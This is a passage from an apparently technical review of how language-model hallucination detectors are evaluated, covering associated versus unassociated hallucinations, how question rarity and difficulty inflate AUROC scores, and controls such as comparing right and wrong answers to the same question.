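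In the early layers, the hidden states at the last token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 across prompts in every category. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, because information about each person had made the states more different. It was still about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations, probably because the states mostly reflected the prompts' shared wording.

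This also explains why associated hallucinations have low output entropy, just as correct answers do. Strong information about a person concentrates the probability on a few names, whether or not the right one is among them. Without such information, the probability is spread over many names and the entropy is high.

An unassociated hallucination would probably have a different trajectory across layers from a correct answer, since less information about the subject reaches the last token. An associated hallucination should have much the same trajectory as a correct answer. These are predictions, because Cheang and colleagues didn't test a classifier that follows hidden states or decoded predictions through the whole network. The closest detectors they tested read the subject's hidden states at three neighbouring layers, or attention weights at all layers.

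Cheang and colleagues' labelling method also guarantees part of their result. They labelled a hallucination as associated if blocking attention to the name had a large effect, so attention to the name was bound to matter in those cases. They acknowledge this and point to their experiments with corrupted hidden states as independent evidence. That evidence is only partly independent for the name's hidden states, because they can influence the last token only through attention.

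The labels may also favour low-entropy predictions. Suppose that blocking the name leaves three answers equally probable. A confident prediction of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) then shifts by 0.185 nats, while a hesitant one of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) shifts by 0.014. Confident errors are therefore more likely to pass the threshold and count as associated. Associated errors would then be hard to detect from confidence almost by definition.

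### Detection of the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues trained and tested detectors separately on each kind of error, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For LLaMA-3-8B, the AUROCs were as follows:

| Detector | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token, final layer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject, three neighbouring layers | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject, all layers | 0.92 | 0.58 |
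| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views detected unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as the best probe, without any access to the model. If we weight the two values by how common each kind of error was, page views alone would have an AUROC of about 0.81 on all of LLaMA-3-8B's errors. Many published detectors score no higher than this on other datasets.

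Page views were useless for detecting associated hallucinations, but the last-token probe still reached 0.69, so the hidden state must contain some information about these errors beyond the subject's popularity. A better choice of layer might raise the probe's score.

Fine-tuning the model to decline risky questions had the same problem. After training on unassociated hallucinations, LLaMA-3-8B refused 82% of new questions of that kind. But it refused questions that had led to associated hallucinations about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When trained on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

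### How rarity alone produces a high AUROC

Suppose a test has 500 questions about rare facts, of which a model answers 80% wrongly, and 500 about common facts, of which it answers 20% wrongly:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | 400 | 100 |
| Common facts | 100 | 400 |

A detector that reads only rarity gives every rare question a high risk and every common one a low risk. There are 500 × 500 = 250,000 ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. In 400 × 400 = 160,000 pairs, the wrong answer is about a rare fact and the right answer about a common one, so the detector ranks them correctly. In 80,000 pairs both facts are rare or both are common, which gives a tie. It ranks the other 10,000 pairs the wrong way round:

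AUROC = (160,000 + ½ · 80,000) / 250,000 = 0.80

Within the rare facts, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50, and the same is true within the common facts. A second detector, whose score depends only on whether the answer is wrong, could have the same overall AUROC of 0.80. The overall AUROC therefore can't distinguish the two detectors, but the within-group AUROCs can, because the second detector's would stay at 0.80 in both groups.

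Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a general formula for the same effect. If λ is the share of pairs in which both answers belong to the same group, then

overall AUROC = λ · (AUROC within groups) + (1 − λ) · (AUROC between groups)

In the example, λ is 0.32, the value within groups is 0.50, and the value between groups is 0.94 (160,000/170,000). Bulut treats each question as a separate group. When a test has only one answer per question, λ is zero, and the AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers to different questions.

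### Predicting errors from the question

If the confounder matters in practice, a model's errors should be predictable without looking inside it. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tested this in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They gave only the question to a small text encoder (22.7 million parameters) and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

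Some of these shortcuts come from the format or topic of the question. A yes-or-no question is easier to guess correctly than an open one. A model may also know one field better than another, so the topic alone can predict errors. Faulty labels can create shortcuts too. If a dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, it marks other correct answers as wrong, and a classifier can learn which kinds of question tend to have mislabeled answers.

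Seo and colleagues then tested a probe on the model's hidden states, recorded before it wrote an answer. On ParaRel, a set of factual prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.888, while a predictor that used only the question had 0.826. When they used different topics for training and testing, the scores fell to 0.703 and 0.576. Most of the probe's original score therefore came from the question, but its lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13 when the topic was less useful for prediction.

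The size of this lead depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with four baselines that used the question's text and, in one case, its expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B on the paper's own questions, probing the hidden state was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline. On obscure facts alone, it was 2.5 points less accurate than the best baseline, but that subset had only 153 questions.

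On the public datasets PopQA and TriviaQA, the hidden state added 21 to 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B, several times as much as for Qwen. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained the model to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, which may have strengthened the signal.

The finished answer can add information that the question lacks. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of small models that run on users' own devices, tested this on medical exam questions. A classifier on the question's text had an AUROC of 0.53, a probe on the hidden state before the answer reached 0.63, and a probe on the hidden state after the answer reached 0.83. On difficult reasoning tasks, a classifier on the question's text alone reached 0.74. A probe score of 0.83 would therefore be a much larger improvement over the question's text on the medical questions than on the reasoning tasks.

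### Right and wrong answers to one question

The strictest control compares a right and a wrong answer from the same model to the same question. The subject's popularity and the question's difficulty are then the same for both answers, so a detector that uses only these has an AUROC of 0.50.

Bulut applied this control to a probe that predicts early in a solution whether it will succeed. A version of Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 256 times. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 across problems, but 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. A score based only on how often the model solved the same problem in its other attempts reached 0.981 across problems.

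The probe stayed at chance within problems four tokens into a solution, when there may be little to detect, and at nine later points, up to 512 tokens. A probe that Bulut trained on differences within problems reached at most 0.556 on average. These results concern unfinished reasoning read from token to token, so they don't rule out a signal in a finished answer or in the changes across layers.

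One test did find a signal that distinguishes correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. Before the model had stated an answer, a probe ranked the correct attempt above the incorrect one in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for a baseline that used token probabilities and question features.

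Much of this signal may reflect how close the model was to stating an answer, with quicker attempts more often wrong. In a second set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong attempt stated its answer first and 52% of the time otherwise.

Comparing answers to the same question also leaves out every fact that the model always gets wrong, because the comparison needs some correct answers. The omitted errors may include some of the most harmful ones.

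### Errors that repeat across samples

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, studied errors of this kind. They asked four models each question three times and looked at the questions a model got wrong every time. If at least two of the answers agreed, they called the error a Ghost, and if all three differed, they called it Flickering. One model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, though he plays football. When the same model was asked who composed "The Mission", its three answers were James Horner, the Doors and "various".

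Disagreement between the sampled answers detected varying errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but repeated errors with an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.55. Darshan and colleagues point out that this result is largely circular, since they used agreement both to define the groups and to detect the errors. When they compared the wording or meaning of the complete responses, the gap in AUROC between the two kinds of error shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, though these measures still depend on how much the samples vary.

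A stricter test used two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. These models don't write from left to right. They start with masked text and fill it in over 128 denoising steps, so each answer has a trajectory of its own. The researchers recorded when each token of the answer became fixed, how confident the model was before that, and how much its confidence jumped at that moment. A linear classifier used these features without any information about the other samples:

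| Model | Dataset | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | TriviaQA | 0.631 | 0.737 |
| LLaDA | HotpotQA | 0.598 | 0.721 |
| LLaDA | PopQA | 0.794 | 0.886 |
| Dream | TriviaQA | 0.602 | 0.637 |
| Dream | HotpotQA | 0.626 | 0.699 |
| Dream | PopQA | 0.645 | 0.808 |

Repeated errors were harder to detect in all six cases, although the first two differences for Dream could be due to chance. The AUROCs above 0.5 suggest that a trajectory can help detect errors that repeated sampling misses. But these trajectories run across denoising steps, so they are only indirect evidence about layers. The classifier also compared answers to different questions, so some of its success may again come from differences in question difficulty.

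Repeated errors differ from associated ones. Associated hallucinations were more common for popular subjects, but popularity didn't explain which errors repeated on PopQA (AUROC 0.41). Noto, for example, is an obscure player, and "baseball" may just be a likely guess for a sport.

Whether an error repeats also depends on the model, not just the question. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of them, LLaDA repeated an answer while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. A detector that works on one model's errors may therefore do much worse on another's, even with the same questions.

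Similarly, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that perplexity, entropy and related scores tracked whether an answer stayed the same across prompts more closely than whether it was correct.

### Popular wrong answers

So far popularity has meant how well known the subject is, but the answer can also be popular or obscure. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer.

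In about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's errors, depending on the dataset, the wrong answer was more popular than the true one. The pattern was strongest for birthplaces, where the model often named a large city. It was weaker for films, where the typical wrong director was less well known than the true one, with a median of 5 language editions compared with 21.

Confidence in wrong answers also tended to rise with joint mentions of the subject and the answer. For Llama-3-8B, Ni and colleagues found a correlation among errors of 0.27 for films and 0.46 for songs after controlling for the popularity of the subject and the answer. For birthplaces the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.10, perhaps because few articles mention both a player and the city. The results for films and songs fit with associated hallucinations, in which a false answer looks like recall because it is strongly linked to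 the subject.

A detector could pass a test that matches subjects by popularity and still be responding to how well known the answers are rather than to whether they are correct. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question doesn't prevent this, since the right answer may be better known.

### Controls for rarity and difficulty

Each control removes a different part of the problem:

| Control | What it rules out | What remains |
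|---|---|---|
| Popularity as a baseline | Credit for information that page views already provide | Other sources of difficulty |
| Matching by popularity | A score that reads only how well known the subject is | Hard questions about well-known subjects |
| Scores within difficulty bands | Most differences in difficulty | Differences within a band |
| Right and wrong answers to one question | Any score that depends only on the question | The answer's popularity; questions the model always gets wrong |

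Difficulty bands require a measure of difficulty, and popularity is often a poor one. In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) split the questions in four datasets into an easier and a harder half and compared the accuracy of ten models on the two halves. When they split the questions by popularity, the difference ranged from −0.32 to 0.15 standard deviations, where a negative value means that the supposedly easier half was harder.

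Their own method asks a language model for plausible wrong answers and rates a question as harder when many of them are similarly convincing. It gave differences between 0.75 and 1.09. Popularity worked much better on Cheang and colleagues' data, probably because all their questions asked for the same few facts about people. The tested model's strengths may also differ from the average of ten models, so the share of repeated attempts it gets right would be a more direct measure of difficulty.

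Researchers training a probe under such controls can also remove what the answers to one question have in common. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) describes a procedure for diffusion language models that subtracts the average hidden state of each problem's attempts. It also keeps all attempts at a problem in the same split of the data, so that the probe isn't tested on problems from its training set.

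A few studies of trajectories across layers have used related controls. Jiang and colleagues held each fact fixed and changed its wording, but they trained and tested their classifier on all the facts mixed together. Chen and colleagues used late-settling tokens to choose among answers to the same question. Eusebi and colleagues compared answers within groups of similar final confidence. This controls for the part of difficulty that confidence reflects, but rarity could still vary within each group.

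Benchmarks that supply a right and a wrong answer to every question also prevent a detector from succeeding on the question alone. TriLens's test on HaluEval has this advantage over tests on freely written answers. However, the supplied answers can differ in style. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text control addresses this problem, but it doesn't reveal a shortcut based on how well known a subject is.

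Chain-of-Embedding is more exposed to differences in difficulty, because in its main tests the model wrote one answer to each question. The main results for Chain-of-Embedding, ICR Probe and TriLens are AUROCs for whole datasets, with no separate values for rare and common facts. Since prediction depth is related to difficulty in language models, a trajectory score could easily pick up difficulty too.

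### Uses of a rarity signal

A detector that recognises only rare facts can still help decide when to check an answer. In the example with 1,000 questions, looking up every rare fact would take 500 searches and cover 400 of the 500 errors. The same number of random searches would cover about 250. If the model instead declined to answer every question about a rare fact, it would also withhold 100 correct answers.

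Mozafari and colleagues suggest sending hard questions to a stronger model or a human reviewer, or requiring sources for the answer. Bulut also considers information about difficulty useful for such decisions, even when it reveals nothing about a particular attempt.

Popularity can also improve an existing detector. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict correctness from the model's confidence, which gave an average AUROC of 0.840. Adding the number of articles that mention both the subject and the answer raised it to 0.877. On a new dataset the gain was smaller, from 0.828 to 0.845.

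Such counts require a question with an identifiable subject and answer. A signal from inside the model could replace them when there is no entity to look up or a search would take too long. But in the example, a system that checks only rare facts would miss the 100 errors about common ones. Many of LLaMA-3-8B's errors about well-known people were associated hallucinations, and the best probe that Cheang and colleagues tested reached only 0.69 on these. For this reason, they recommend checking answers against outside sources.
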